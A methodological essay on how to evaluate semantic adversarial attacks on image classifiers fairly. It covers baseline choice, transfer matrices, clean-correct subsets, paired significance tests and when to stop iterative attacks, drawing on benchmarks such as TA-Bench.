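White-box success rates barely distinguish attacks on undefended classifiers, since iterative pixel-wise attacks already fool these classifiers on nearly every image. Jiang and colleagues ran seven earlier unrestricted attacks on a ResNet-50 and found white-box success rates from 88.0% to 99.0%. A new semantic attack that scores 97% is therefore no more successful than a pixel-wise attack with the usual budget.

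PGD is a more informative baseline when it is run at a range of budgets. Suppose a semantic attack succeeds 97% of the time. If PGD reaches the same rate at ε = 2/255, the semantic attack has only matched noise that hardly anyone would see. If PGD needs ε = 12/255, the semantic attack may have a real advantage, depending on how visible its edits are. On an adversarially trained model, AutoAttack is a better baseline than PGD.

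The baseline should also have the same access to the victim model as the semantic attack. SAE needs only the predicted label, so comparing it with PGD, which needs gradients, puts SAE at a disadvantage. A fairer baseline is a pixel-wise attack that also needs only labels and has the same query limit, which is 1,000 for SAE.

### One result against six transfer baselines

The choice of baseline matters most for transfer, because transfer attacks vary widely in strength. The table below gives results from Wang and colleagues' benchmark with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255. Suppose a new semantic attack averages 45% on the same test.

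| Baseline | Published average ASR | New attack's margin | Average ASR, seven undefended victims | New attack's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | +17.3 | 19.6% | +25.4 |
| FGSM | 30.3% | +14.7 | 28.5% | +16.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | +6.7 | 34.3% | +10.7 |
| VMI-FGSM | 52.7% | −7.7 | 54.6% | −9.6 |
| MEF | 77.5% | −32.5 | 86.7% | −41.7 |
| OPS | 91.2% | −46.2 | 96.5% | −51.5 |

An author who ran only I-FGSM could announce a lead of 17 points. Against OPS, the same attack is 46 points behind.

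The published averages cover 13 models: the seven undefended victims, five defences and the surrogate. Including the surrogate inflates the averages of attacks that overfit to it. I-FGSM gets 7.7 of its 27.7 points from the surrogate, ResNet-50. Without the surrogate, but with the defences still in the average, FGSM's lead over I-FGSM grows from 2.6 points to 7.0. The new attack's 45% is comparable with the baseline's average only if both cover the same models.

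The three strongest attacks in the table all look beyond the gradient at a single image. VMI-FGSM adds a correction V to the gradient in MI-FGSM's momentum rule:

V(x) = (average of ∇L(x′, y) over points x′ near x) − ∇L(x, y)

In Wang and colleagues' formula, the attack uses ∇L(x, y) + V(x). V(x) is the average gradient of the surrounding points minus the gradient at x, so the sum is just that average. MEF searches for "flat" regions, where an image stays adversarial even if it changes slightly, by looking for the worst points nearby. OPS calculates gradients on images altered with random transformations and perturbations. It had the highest average of all the untargeted attacks in the benchmark, though newer attacks may have overtaken it.

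A real semantic attack comes very close to the hypothetical one. DiffAttack, the diffusion attack from *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, averaged 45.2% on the seven undefended victims, about 11 points above MI-FGSM and about 9 below VMI-FGSM. It did worse than MI-FGSM on VGG-16 (51.3% against 57.9%) but better on the vision transformer ViT (30.7% against 14.5%).

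Weak baselines are just as common in papers on pixel-wise attacks. Wang and colleagues list 21 gradient-based attacks after VMI-FGSM, and ten of them have a lower average than VMI-FGSM. They attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers. They also criticise authors who compare input-transformation attacks only with attacks that modify the gradient rule, since input transformations often do better anyway.

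For similar reasons, they advise against directly comparing attacks from different categories. Such attacks can often be combined, so comparing them as rivals may mislead. This is good advice for testing whether a new component is useful. But a paper that says semantic attacks transfer better than pixel-wise ones is already comparing categories, and only a strong pixel-wise attack can test that claim. OPS is less relevant if the paper claims only that a new semantic attack improves on earlier ones.

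Targeted attacks need their own baselines, because one chosen from the untargeted ranking would be weak. OPS averaged only 23.7% on the seven undefended victims when it had to produce a particular wrong label. L2T, which learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step, averaged 77.6%. In their text, Wang and colleagues name Everywhere Attack as the best of the targeted attacks that transform the input, but L2T has the higher average in their table.

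### Testing new ideas on a strong optimiser

Many of these improvements can be combined, so it is unclear which of them an "MI-FGSM" or "I-FGSM" baseline should include. Li and colleagues studied this in their benchmark, TA-Bench, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all the victims classified correctly, a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. Ten classifiers took turns as the surrogate. The benchmark reports the victims' remaining accuracy, averaged over all surrogates, so a lower value means a stronger attack. Because the victims classified every original correctly, the success rate is 100% minus this accuracy.

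Li and colleagues ran a grid search over combinations of input augmentations and optimisers. The best combination, UN-DP-DI²-TI-PI-FGSM, does the following:

- adds uniform noise to the image (UN)
- drops random patches of the perturbation (DP)
- resizes and pads the image at random (DI²)
- shifts the image (TI)
- uses momentum that looks ahead along the previous gradient (PI).

The augmented attack reduced average accuracy to 42.42% (a 57.6% success rate), compared with 91.58% (8.4%) for plain I-FGSM. It used only one augmented copy per step, so the gain did not come from averaging extra gradients.

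Replacing the look-ahead momentum with MI-FGSM's ordinary momentum made little difference, and accuracy was 42.46%. Adding more augmentation didn't always help. Accuracy rose to 43.12% when Li and colleagues also rescaled the pixel values, and to 44.11% when they mixed in parts of other pictures. They suggest that the images had become too unlike real ones. They used the default settings for each component, so careful tuning might find a better combination.

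They advise authors to test new ideas on a strong common optimiser like this one, and their results for NAA show why. NAA estimates how much each neuron in a middle layer matters to the classification and suppresses the important ones. Adding it to plain I-FGSM cut average accuracy from 91.58% to 72.65%, the best result of any method that changes the loss or the gradient calculation and works on all ten surrogates. Adding it to the strong combination gave 42.60%, slightly worse than the combination alone. A related method, FIA, made the attack much weaker, raising accuracy to 54.14%. Some methods still improved the attack. For example, SE, a method for vision transformers, lowered average accuracy from 36.58% to 18.61% with a DeiT-B surrogate.

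Li and colleagues also tested whether extra computation explained some published gains. Variance tuning, the method behind VMI-FGSM, calculates 20 gradients per step. They built a simple baseline that adds random noise to the image and averages the same number of gradients, and it transferred better than variance tuning. Similar baselines beat two other methods, IR and TAIG. This fits the formula above, in which the correction amounts to averaging over nearby points. VMI-FGSM is still a useful baseline, but beating it with more gradient calculations per step doesn't show that a new attack's idea caused the improvement.

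The same reasoning applies to semantic attacks that follow a surrogate's gradient. If a new diffusion attack includes momentum and random resizing, the pixel-wise baseline should include them too. Otherwise the diffusion model gets credit for gains that any iterative attack could have had. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with attacks that train a generator to produce pixel-wise perturbations. With the same ResNet-152 surrogate, the victim models' accuracy was 52.91% under the best of these attacks and 31.14% under the strong combination.

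### Carlini-Wagner as a transfer baseline

Carlini-Wagner's reputation as a strong attack comes from white-box tests, but there is fairly old evidence that it transfers poorly. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, made adversarial images on each of 18 ImageNet classifiers and tested them on the other 17, which gave 306 pairs of models. For untargeted attacks, FGSM transferred best, followed by I-FGSM, EAD-L1 (a version of Carlini-Wagner that also penalises the L1 norm), and lastly Carlini-Wagner itself.

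Raising the confidence parameter κ improved Carlini-Wagner's transfer only slightly, and the attack still transferred much less well than I-FGSM. A larger κ also makes it harder to find any image that meets the confidence requirement. With κ = 40, Carlini-Wagner almost never succeeded on the small network MobileNet-0.50-160, even though the network was among the easiest to fool by other measures. Su and colleagues attribute this to differences in logit scale between networks. Their transfer rates included failed attempts, so a κ too large for the surrogate could also lower the measured transfer.

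The ranking needs some caution because the attacks made changes of different sizes. Su and colleagues ran I-FGSM with budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of the brightness range, or about 26 to 77 levels out of 255, while Carlini-Wagner looked for the smallest L2 change that worked. Part of the gap therefore comes from the difference in distance, as in the linear example with two models. The study shows that Carlini-Wagner in its usual form transfers badly, but not that its loss function would transfer badly at an equal budget.

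The usual form of the Carlini-Wagner attack is the one that matters when choosing a baseline. Transfer attacks have improved since 2018, and Wang and colleagues' table of gradient-based attacks omits Carlini-Wagner. Beating it in transfer is an easy test for a semantic attack. Carlini-Wagner remains a reasonable baseline for a different claim, that an attack can make a known model output a chosen wrong label with a small change to the input.

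### Papers that compare semantic attacks with each other

Some recent papers leave ordinary pixel-wise attacks out of their main comparison. The one in *TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers seven other attacks, all of them unrestricted. TRAIL fine-tunes a diffusion model separately for each image over 100 rounds, with one loss that rewards misclassification by a surrogate classifier and another that penalises distance from the original. It then adds some noise to the image and lets the adapted model remove it, using the surrogate's gradient to steer each step. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TRAIL fooled seven other classifiers on an average of 75.1% of images, while DiffAttack came second with 67.3%.

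Xue and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect pixel-wise attacks to transfer less well. One can replace a limit on the size of the perturbation δ with a penalty, λ‖δ‖, in the attacker's loss. This penalty is the negative logarithm of exp(−λ‖δ‖), so it acts like a prior probability that favours small changes, but it contains no information about what real images look like. The perturbation can therefore draw only on features that the surrogate has learned, and it transfers only if the victim has learned the same ones. Xue and colleagues argue that a diffusion model supplies a prior based on real images.

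The argument is plausible for I-FGSM, which transfers poorly. It doesn't hold for pixel-wise attacks in general, since OPS works within a norm limit and averaged 96.5% on Wang and colleagues' seven undefended victim models. Experiments are needed to establish whether TRAIL beats strong pixel-wise attacks, and the tables in Xue and colleagues' paper don't show this. Yet in discussing defences, they claim a large advantage over "all existing restricted adversarial attack methods", meaning norm-limited ones, although the accompanying table compares TRAIL with the same seven unrestricted attacks.

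Jiang and colleagues also compare their attack, APA (Adversary Preferences Alignment), mainly with unrestricted attacks, but they took more care to match one of them to APA. APA uses momentum, as does ACA, an earlier diffusion attack. DiffPGD makes a pixel-wise perturbation and then redraws the image with a diffusion model. It did not use momentum, so they added it and called the result DiffPGD-MI. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, DiffPGD-MI averaged 57.5% on the other models. APA averaged 75.3% when it approximated the gradient through the diffusion model and 88.0% when it calculated that gradient in full.

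Adding momentum to DiffPGD probably made a considerable difference. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, momentum raised I-FGSM's average on the undefended victim models by 14.7 points. The effect on DiffPGD could be larger or smaller, but a gain of that size would be close to the 17.8 points by which the faster version of APA beat DiffPGD-MI. If APA had been compared only with plain DiffPGD, readers could not have told how much of its lead came from momentum.

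Augmentation is harder to separate. APA mixes the final picture with intermediate ones from the denoising process, then applies random padding, resizing and brightness changes before passing the result to the surrogate. When Jiang and colleagues removed this augmentation, the faster version's average fell from 75.3% to 54.9%, which is below ACA's 59.5%. Much of APA's advantage over ACA therefore seems to depend on augmentation. ACA still isn't clearly better than APA without augmentation, because ACA distorts the structure of the pictures more. Testing ACA with the same augmentation would show how much the rest of APA's design contributes.

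The choice of baseline also matters among semantic attacks. With a MobileNet-v2 surrogate, TRAIL averaged 75.3%, 13 points more than DiffAttack and almost 56 points more than ColorFool, which scored 19.6%. The classifiers already misclassified an average of 9.6% of the original photographs, so ColorFool added only ten points.

### Matching quality and adapting to defences

A claim of naturalness needs a baseline matched to the semantic attack on either visible change or success rate. Researchers can adjust the pixel-wise attack's budget until people rate its images as about as altered as the semantic attack's, then compare success rates. Alternatively, they can match the success rates and compare the ratings. An MI-FGSM attack at 16/255 does not automatically meet either condition. If viewers find its noise more obvious than the semantic edit, the semantic attack may have merit even with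 a lower success rate.

How well an attack preserves image quality can affect its success rate as much as a change of method does. Jiang and colleagues also tested a version of APA that adjusts the diffusion model's text prompt instead of the image's latent. This version preserved the original image much better, but the average transfer success rate dropped from 88.0% to 62.1%. Xue and colleagues saw the same trade-off in TRAIL, where adding more noise steps to the image before rebuilding it raised the success rate but made the result less similar to the original. It is therefore better to run both the new attack and the baseline at several strengths than to compare one setting of each.

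For a claim about defences, the pixel-wise baseline has to take the defence into account. Suppose a defence removes noise from an image before classifying it. PGD computed on the classifier alone will often fail against this defence, but an attacker who knows about it can calculate gradients through the noise removal too, using expectation over transformation if the removal is random. A semantic attack that beats only PGD that ignores the defence may have done so because the defence was designed for pixel noise. The semantic attack should also be tested against a defence trained on the same kind of edit.

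Xue and colleagues made their adversarial images on an undefended MobileNet-v2 and tested them on ten defences. This shows how well the images fool a defence the attacker does not know about, which is a realistic situation. It gives little evidence of which kind of attack a defence is fundamentally weak against.

### Three controls

Comparing a semantic attack with a standard attack shows whether it is stronger, but not why. If a colour attack beats MI-FGSM, it may have found colours that exploit the classifier's weaknesses, or the classifier may do badly on oddly coloured pictures in general. The simplest way to find out is to make the same kind of edit without adversarial optimisation.

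SAE's first random colour shift, which succeeds just over 14% of the time, is a rough version of this control, but SAE's later trials also allow larger shifts. A better control would keep the edits the same size, for example by giving each photograph the colour shift that the attack had found for another photograph.

Diffusion attacks need a control in which the picture is rebuilt without an attack, because rebuilding alone can change a classifier's prediction. Jiang and colleagues report that classifiers misclassified 6.83% of the original photographs and 7.60% of those their fine-tuned model had rebuilt with no attack, so rebuilding explains less than one percentage point of APA's success rate. But APA's final images differ from the originals more than the rebuilt ones do. Moving the latent the same distance as the attack, but in a random direction, would test whether the size of the edit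 matters. Xue and colleagues' tables include results for the original photographs but not for photographs rebuilt without the adversarial loss.

Another useful control makes the edit first and then runs a pixel-wise attack on the edited picture. It tests whether optimising the semantic change is better than making an ordinary semantic change and adding optimised noise. Here is how the numbers might look for a colour attack, with MI-FGSM as the pixel-wise attack:

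| Images | Misclassified by the victim |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 7% |
| Random recolouring of the same size | 15% |
| MI-FGSM on the originals | 34% |
| Random recolouring, then MI-FGSM | 41% |
| The new colour attack | 45% |

The new attack is 11 points ahead of MI-FGSM but only four points ahead of random recolouring followed by MI-FGSM, and with 1,000 images, part of the four-point gap could be chance. Most of the advantage over MI-FGSM comes from changing the colours at all rather than from choosing them well. Images from the combined baseline contain both a colour change and pixel noise, so the author should measure the noise budget from the recoloured picture and report that the total change is larger.

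Qiu and colleagues ran a control of this type for SemanticAdv, using a Carlini-Wagner attack after the attribute edit. DiffPGD-MI instead runs the pixel-wise attack before the diffusion model. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, it came within two points of ACA, which optimises the latent directly. With MobileViT, a small transformer-based model, the gap was 16 points (40.9% against 56.9%). Optimising in the latent space therefore seems to help far more with some surrogates than with others, and a control with only one surrogate could miss this.

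The remaining control is a comparison with other semantic attacks, which shows whether a new method improves on existing ones of its type. A pixel-wise baseline cannot show this. The comparison should include a recent attack of the same kind, since SAE and ColorFool are now easy to beat, and each attack should have the same momentum, augmentation and surrogate as the new one. If matching these settings changes a published attack, the author should report results for both versions.

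### Why the old baselines are still useful

FGSM, I-FGSM and SAE are still useful baselines. They take little compute, and many people have run them, so an unexpected result is more likely to come from an error in the set-up than from something new about the attack.

Standard attacks also make it possible to compare papers. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a MobileNet-v2 victim, DiffAttack has a success rate of 77.0% in Xue and colleagues' tables but 51.3% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The two experiments may have used different model weights, attack settings, or limits on the size of the change. The tables have no simpler attack in common, so readers can't tell from them whether the victim was harder to fool or the attack was weaker.

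By contrast, Xue et al. and Jiang et al. have five older attacks in common. This table gives the success rates for images made on a ResNet-50 and tested on a ResNet-152.

| Attack | Xue and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 28.2% | 46.5% |
| cAdv | 31.9% | 37.0% |
| ColorFool | 21.6% | 21.0% |
| NCF (Natural Color Fool) | 59.7% | 60.5% |
| ACA | 65.3% | 61.7% |

For four of the five attacks, the two papers' scores differ by no more than about five points, so the victim models were probably similar. The SAE scores differ by 18 points, which suggests that the two groups ran it differently. ResNet-152 misclassified about 6% of the original photographs in both papers, but Inception v3 misclassified 19.9% in one and 4.8% in the other. Scores on Inception v3 are therefore not comparable between the two papers, even for the same attack.

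An old baseline gives such checks a fixed reference point, and it is misleading only when it is the strongest attack in the table. For the same reason, authors should run every baseline themselves instead of copying scores from another paper.

### A minimum set for each claim

The sets below assume all attacks use the same images, and the same surrogate where there is one. The author should also report the number of gradient calculations or queries per image for each attack.

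| Claim | Pixel-wise baselines | Controls and semantic rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Higher success on a known model | PGD with restarts at several budgets; AutoAttack if the model is adversarially trained; Carlini-Wagner if the claim is about small targeted changes | A random edit of the same size; the strongest earlier semantic attack with the same access |
| Better transfer | MI-FGSM as the common reference; an iterative attack with the new method's own momentum and augmentation; a leading attack from a recent benchmark, such as OPS for untargeted or L2T for targeted attacks | The edit without optimisation; the edit followed by a pixel-wise transfer attack; a recent semantic attack with the same upgrades |
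| More natural images | The baseline for success or transfer, at several budgets, including one that viewers rate as equally altered | The original photographs; a recent semantic attack at several strengths |
| Success against defences | AutoAttack for adversarial training; for other defences, an attack that calculates gradients through the defence and averages over any randomness | The edit without optimisation, on the defended model; the new attack against a defence trained on the same kind of edit |

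## Measuring transfer between models

Which of two attacks transfers better can depend on which images are counted, which victim models are tested, and how each victim model resizes images before classifying them.

### The transfer matrix

The researcher chooses the test images before running any attack and uses the same ones throughout. Listing the images' file names, as Li and colleagues promised to do for TA-Bench, lets other people attack the same set.

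The surrogates and victims should come from different architecture families. Convolutional networks all slide small learned filters over the picture, so an image may fool two of them only because of a weakness in that design. TA-Bench uses five convolutional networks, four vision transformers (which cut the picture into patches and relate every patch to every other) and MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between patches more simply. Each of the ten models serves as both surrogate and victim.

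After running every attack on every surrogate, the researcher saves the results as image files and passes them to the victim models. Each victim should apply the preprocessing it would use in deployment. For a ResNet-50 victim, Li and colleagues stretch the image to 256 × 256 pixels and cut out the central 224 × 224. If the attacker's image was 224 pixels wide, the crop keeps only the central 77% of its area, and the stretching blends neighbouring pixels. Because the attacker doesn't know the victim's preprocessing, Li and colleagues advise resizing the surrogate's input without cropping it, since pixels outside a crop would get no gradient and the attack would leave them unchanged.

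Many earlier papers fed adversarial images to the victim models unchanged or only resized, without each model's own preprocessing. Li and colleagues measured the effect with I-FGSM images made on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255. The victims' average accuracy was 86.16% without the preprocessing and 87.79% with it. The difference is small, but it could bias a comparison with a semantic attack. Stretching and cropping disturb fine pixel noise, whereas a uniform colour shift like SAE's should remain almost intact. Skipping the preprocessing would therefore probably inflate the measured success of the pixel-wise baseline more than that of the semantic attack.

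The results go into a matrix with a row for each surrogate and a column for each victim. Qiu and colleagues present SemanticAdv's transfer between face-recognition models this way. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact example for PGD on four adversarially trained classifiers, using a budget of 4/255 and 500 original images that all four models classified correctly. The table shows the success rates in per cent, with row averages added.

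| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B | Average on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | (32.2) | 1.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 | (14.2) | 7.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| ViT-B | 7.4 | 1.6 | (42.0) | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Swin-B | 7.0 | 2.2 | 13.6 | (32.4) | 7.6 |

The bracketed cells on the diagonal are white-box results, because the surrogate and the victim are the same model. The other twelve cells average 5.8%. Including the diagonal would double the average to 11.9% without any change in transfer. Comparing rows shows which surrogates produce the most transferable images (here Swin-B), and comparing columns shows which victims are hardest to fool (here ConvNeXt-B).

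TA-Bench's accuracy figures summarise the same kind of matrix. The average accuracy (AA) for a surrogate is the mean accuracy of the victims on images made with it. For the matrix above, the four AAs would be 95.5%, 93.6%, 95.2% and 92.4%, and their mean, which TA-Bench calls the average AA (AAA), would be 94.2%. TA-Bench also reports the worst and best AA over all surrogates (WAA and BAA), which show whether an attack's success depends on the choice of surrogate. A paper that uses these names should say whether "best" means best for the attacker or for the victim.

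When victims differ a lot in robustness, Wang, Zheng and colleagues also divide the transfer success rate by the victim's own white-box success rate. With the ResNet-50 surrogate, PGD fooled ViT-B six times as often as ConvNeXt-B (8.4% against 1.4%), but ViT-B is also easier to attack directly. The normalised rates are 20% for ViT-B and 10% for ConvNeXt-B, so most of the gap comes from the difference in the victims' general robustness.

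This ratio is useful for comparing victims under one attack but misleading for comparing attacks. OPS, the best untargeted transfer attack in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, is weaker than PGD in white-box use on these robust models. When transferred from ConvNeXt-B to ResNet-50, OPS succeeded on 8.8% of the images and PGD on 6.8%. Dividing these rates by each attack's white-box rate on ResNet-50 (13.4% for OPS and 32.2% for PGD) gives 66% and 21%. This widens OPS's lead from 2 points to 45, mainly because its white-box rate is low.

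### Which images to count

The choice of denominator can also change which attack has the higher ordinary success rate. Suppose two attacks run on the same 1,000 images. Attack A fools the surrogate on all 1,000 images and the victim on 400. Attack B fools the surrogate on 600 images and the victim on 300 of those, and its other 400 images fool neither model.

| Denominator | Attack A | Attack B |
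|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 images | 40% | 30% |
| Only images that fooled the surrogate | 40% | 50% |

Both figures for B are correct, but they apply to different attackers. An attacker who must fool the victim with a particular photograph has a 30% chance with B. An attacker who can choose among many photographs would test them on the surrogate first and send only the successes, half of which would fool the victim. But an attacker using A could also be selective, for example by sending only the 600 images with the highest surrogate loss. A fair comparison therefore uses either all the images for both attacks or the best 600 for each.

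Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) used the narrower denominator in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, which tested 12 attacks on 18 victims. Their "fooling rate" divides the number of images that fool both surrogate and victim by the number that fool the surrogate. The choice of denominator makes little difference for most of their attacks, which fooled the surrogate nearly every time. The exception is IR, the "interaction-reduced" attack from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* by Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020). IR penalises parts of the perturbation that work only in combination, on the theory that such combinations overfit to the surrogate.

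With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a VGG16 victim, IR's fooling rate was 66.3% and MI-FGSM's was 62.0%. This rate covers only the images on which the attack fooled the surrogate, which were 92.8% of the set for IR and almost 100% for MI-FGSM. IR therefore fooled both models on 61.6% of all images, slightly below the figure for MI-FGSM. Some of the images that failed to fool the surrogate may still have fooled VGG16, so IR's success rate on VGG16 over all images could be anything from 61.6% to 68.8%, and we can't tell from the published numbers which attack was better on this victim.

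Clean errors inflate the success rates in Natural Color Fool's table, and they can also distort the comparison. If the victim was already wrong about 100 of the 1,000 original images and stays wrong about them after attack A, then A caused only 300 of the 400 errors. Its success rate on the 900 images that the victim originally classified correctly is 300 out of 900, or 33%.

The usual remedy is to test only on images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack, known as a common clean-correct subset. TA-Bench requires all its victims to classify each image correctly, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues require this of all surrogates and victims. Yu and colleagues chose images that their seven surrogates classified correctly, but the other eleven victims may have misclassified some of them. Part of those victims' apparent vulnerability to the attack could therefore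 be errors they already made on the clean images.

The subset also has drawbacks. If ten models are each 85% accurate, the share of images they all classify correctly is about 20% if their mistakes are independent and 85% if they all fail on the same images. The subset contains the easier images from the original collection, so attack success rates may be lower than on ordinary photographs. Adding another victim model can shrink the subset again and change every number in the table. Li and colleagues chose accuracy as their measure partly because it lets others add victims more easily. Each model's clean error rate on the full collection is worth reporting alongside the subset results.

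Every attack's success rate must also cover the whole subset. If a semantic attack cannot produce an image for some photographs, perhaps because its segmentation step found no region to recolour, those photographs should count as failures.

### How much of a lead could be chance

A success rate p measured on a sample of n images has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a success rate of 50%, the margin is plus or minus 4.4 percentage points with 500 images, 3.1 with 1,000, and 1.4 with 5,000.

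Comparing two such margins is too cautious when both attacks ran on the same images. Many photographs are so easy or so hard that both attacks succeed or both fail, and these contain no information about which attack is better. A paired test looks only at the photographs on which the attacks disagree. McNemar's test, the standard choice, uses

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where b is the number of images on which only the first attack succeeded and c the number on which only the second did. A value of z beyond about 2 in either direction would occur less than 5% of the time if the attacks were equally strong.

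The earlier example of a colour attack at 45% and random recolouring followed by MI-FGSM at 41% shows the difference this can make. Treating the two rates as if they came from separate samples of 1,000 images gives a lead of 4 points with a margin of 4.3, so chance could explain it. The pairing might look like either of these:

| | Only the colour attack succeeds | Only the combined baseline succeeds | z | Lead with 95% margin |
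|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks mostly agree | 70 | 30 | 4.0 | 4.0 ± 1.9 points |
| Attacks often disagree | 220 | 180 | 2.0 | 4.0 ± 3.9 points |

In the first case the lead is almost certainly real, and in the second it only just passes the test. Two versions of one attack will tend to resemble the first case. A recolouring and a layer of pixel noise probably overlap less in the photographs they succeed on, so comparing a semantic attack with a pixel-wise one takes more images to detect the same lead. Anyone can run this test if a paper lists the images on which each attack succeeded, but not from success rates alone.

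An image that fools one model is more likely to fool another, so the 10,000 results from testing 1,000 images on ten victims are not independent. A simple solution is to calculate the share of victims that each image fools under each attack, then analyse the 1,000 differences between those shares. Attacks with random components, such as SAE's colour draws or the resizing in DI-FGSM, should also be run with several seeds.

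These margins describe how the results might vary with other photographs and the same models, but not with other victim models. DiffAttack did worse than MI-FGSM on VGG-16 but much better on ViT, so a different mix of victims would have changed its average lead far more than a new sample of images would. Authors also should not pick out individual cells that favour their attack. A ten-by-ten matrix has 90 cells off the diagonal, and if two attacks were equally strong, four or five of those cells would still pass a 5% test by chance.

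### Rankings that change with the victim

Yu and colleagues tested whether attack rankings established on convolutional networks hold for other architectures. The 18 models they attacked included vision transformers and two less common types, spiking networks and dynamic networks. Spiking networks pass brief pulses between their units instead of continuous values, and the ones in this study were converted from convolutional networks. Dynamic networks adjust their computation to the image. The ones in this study process a shrunken version first and zoom in on parts of the image if their confidence is still low.

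The following fooling rates are averages, by type of victim, of Yu and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 surrogate with a budget of 16/255. TI trains the perturbation to remain effective when the image shifts slightly. SGM and LinBP change how the gradient flows back through the surrogate. SGM gives more weight to the shortcuts that skip over blocks of layers, and LinBP treats some non-linear steps as linear.

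| Attack | Convolutional (3 victims) | Transformer (7) | Spiking (4) | Dynamic (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 34.0% | 3.4% | 45.4% | 8.4% |
| TI | 28.8% | 4.6% | 48.1% | 26.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 52.2% | 8.1% | 70.3% | 20.1% |
| IR | 59.3% | 9.9% | 60.2% | 16.5% |
| SGM | 70.8% | 16.3% | 68.7% | 23.6% |
| LinBP | 80.0% | 11.4% | 82.9% | 23.3% |

TI ranks last on the convolutional networks, below plain PGD, but first on the dynamic ones. LinBP ranks first on convolutional networks but below SGM on transformers. IR ranks above MI-FGSM on the first two types of network and below it on the other two. Yu and colleagues found similar reversals with other surrogates and reported that the ranking also changed with the perturbation budget.

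An overall average hides these reversals and depends on how many victims of each type the researcher included. Across all 17 victims, LinBP averages 42.4% and SGM 39.5%. LinBP's lead disappears without the four spiking networks, which few people would meet in practice. SGM then averages 30.6% and LinBP 30.0%, a difference too small to matter. Researchers should therefore choose the victims before seeing the results, and report an average for each family before any overall figure.

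All six pixel-wise attacks in the table transfer poorly from a ResNet-50 to transformers, so a semantic attack that does well on transformers may have a real advantage there. Evaluators should try a transformer as the surrogate before concluding this. Yu and colleagues found that, for most attacks, images made on vision transformers transferred best overall. Li and colleagues also found that transformers were generally better surrogates for methods that modify the loss or the gradient calculation. A paper that uses only a ResNet-50 as the surrogate may be comparing its semantic attack and its baseline at their weakest.

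Yu and colleagues propose three measures that treat the 18 models as a group. The first averages the models' outputs and counts how often the adversarial images fool this combined classifier. The second is the mean number of models that each image fools, including its own surrogate. The third and strictest is the share of images that fool all 18. With the ResNet-50 surrogate, LinBP fooled more models per image than SGM (8.3 against 7.7), but SGM fooled the combined classifier more often (21.6% against 13.4%) and had more images that fooled every model (1.2% against 0.5%). DI-FGSM with a ViT-B/16 surrogate did best on the strictest measure, but only 5.6% of its images fooled all 18 models.

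The mean number of models fooled is the easiest measure to interpret for most claims about semantic attacks. The all-models rate suits a claim that an edit works on almost every model, but a single robust victim model can push the rate close to zero.

### Choosing when to stop the attack

Iterative attacks raise another difficulty, since each step produces a candidate image. The surrogate's loss normally keeps rising with more steps, but transfer may not. Wang, Ren and colleagues ran attacks for 100 steps and found that MI-FGSM transferred best at an intermediate step, so testing only the final image would have understated its transferability. If researchers tune the number of steps for a new attack but leave the baseline's arbitrary, part of the difference between the two attacks may come from stopping the baseline at the wrong step.

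Wang, Ren and colleagues addressed this by using leave-one-out validation to choose the best of the 100 steps for each attack. For each image, they chose the step using all the other images, then scored the attack at that step on the image left out. This kept them from picking a step because it happened to fool the victim model on the image being scored.

If the researcher chooses the number of steps by measuring success on the victim model, the choice uses information that a transfer-only attacker would not have. This is acceptable for comparing the potential of two attacks, provided both get the same treatment. For a claim about what a real attacker could achieve, it is better to choose the number of steps on separate images, using a model that doesn't appear in the results. The same applies to a diffusion attack's number of noise steps and a colour attack's permitted range.

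### A stricter protocol

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the common untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255 overstates transfer, because such a large perturbation may damage the image enough to make many models fail without exploiting a shared weakness. Their stricter main test is untargeted transfer at 4/255, using only images that all the models classify correctly before the attack. They add targeted transfer at 16/255, because general damage is unlikely to make several models predict the same chosen label. They also tried targeted transfer at 4/255 but regard it as too strict for regular use.

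They compared seven attacks using 500 images, an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate, and ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B as victims. These are the average transfer success rates for five of the attacks:

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
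| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

The transfer success rate of OPS, the best attack, falls from 71.9% to 14.3% when the budget shrinks from 16/255 to 4/255. OPS still fools its own surrogate on 96.4% of the images at 4/255, so the attack is working. MEF, AWT and BFA rank in reverse order at the smaller budget, but they are within two percentage points of one another at both budgets, and 500 images are too few to rank them reliably.

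The fall in success doesn't necessarily mean that damage to the picture was helping the attack, since any norm-limited attack should get weaker with a smaller budget. PGD had the same 16/255 budget and fooled the victims only 6.2% of the time, which suggests that noise of this size causes few errors by itself, but OPS may produce a more disruptive pattern than PGD. A direct test would be to add OPS perturbations made for some photographs to others. If success stayed high, general damage would be the likely explanation, although a perturbation that works on any photograph could have the same effect.

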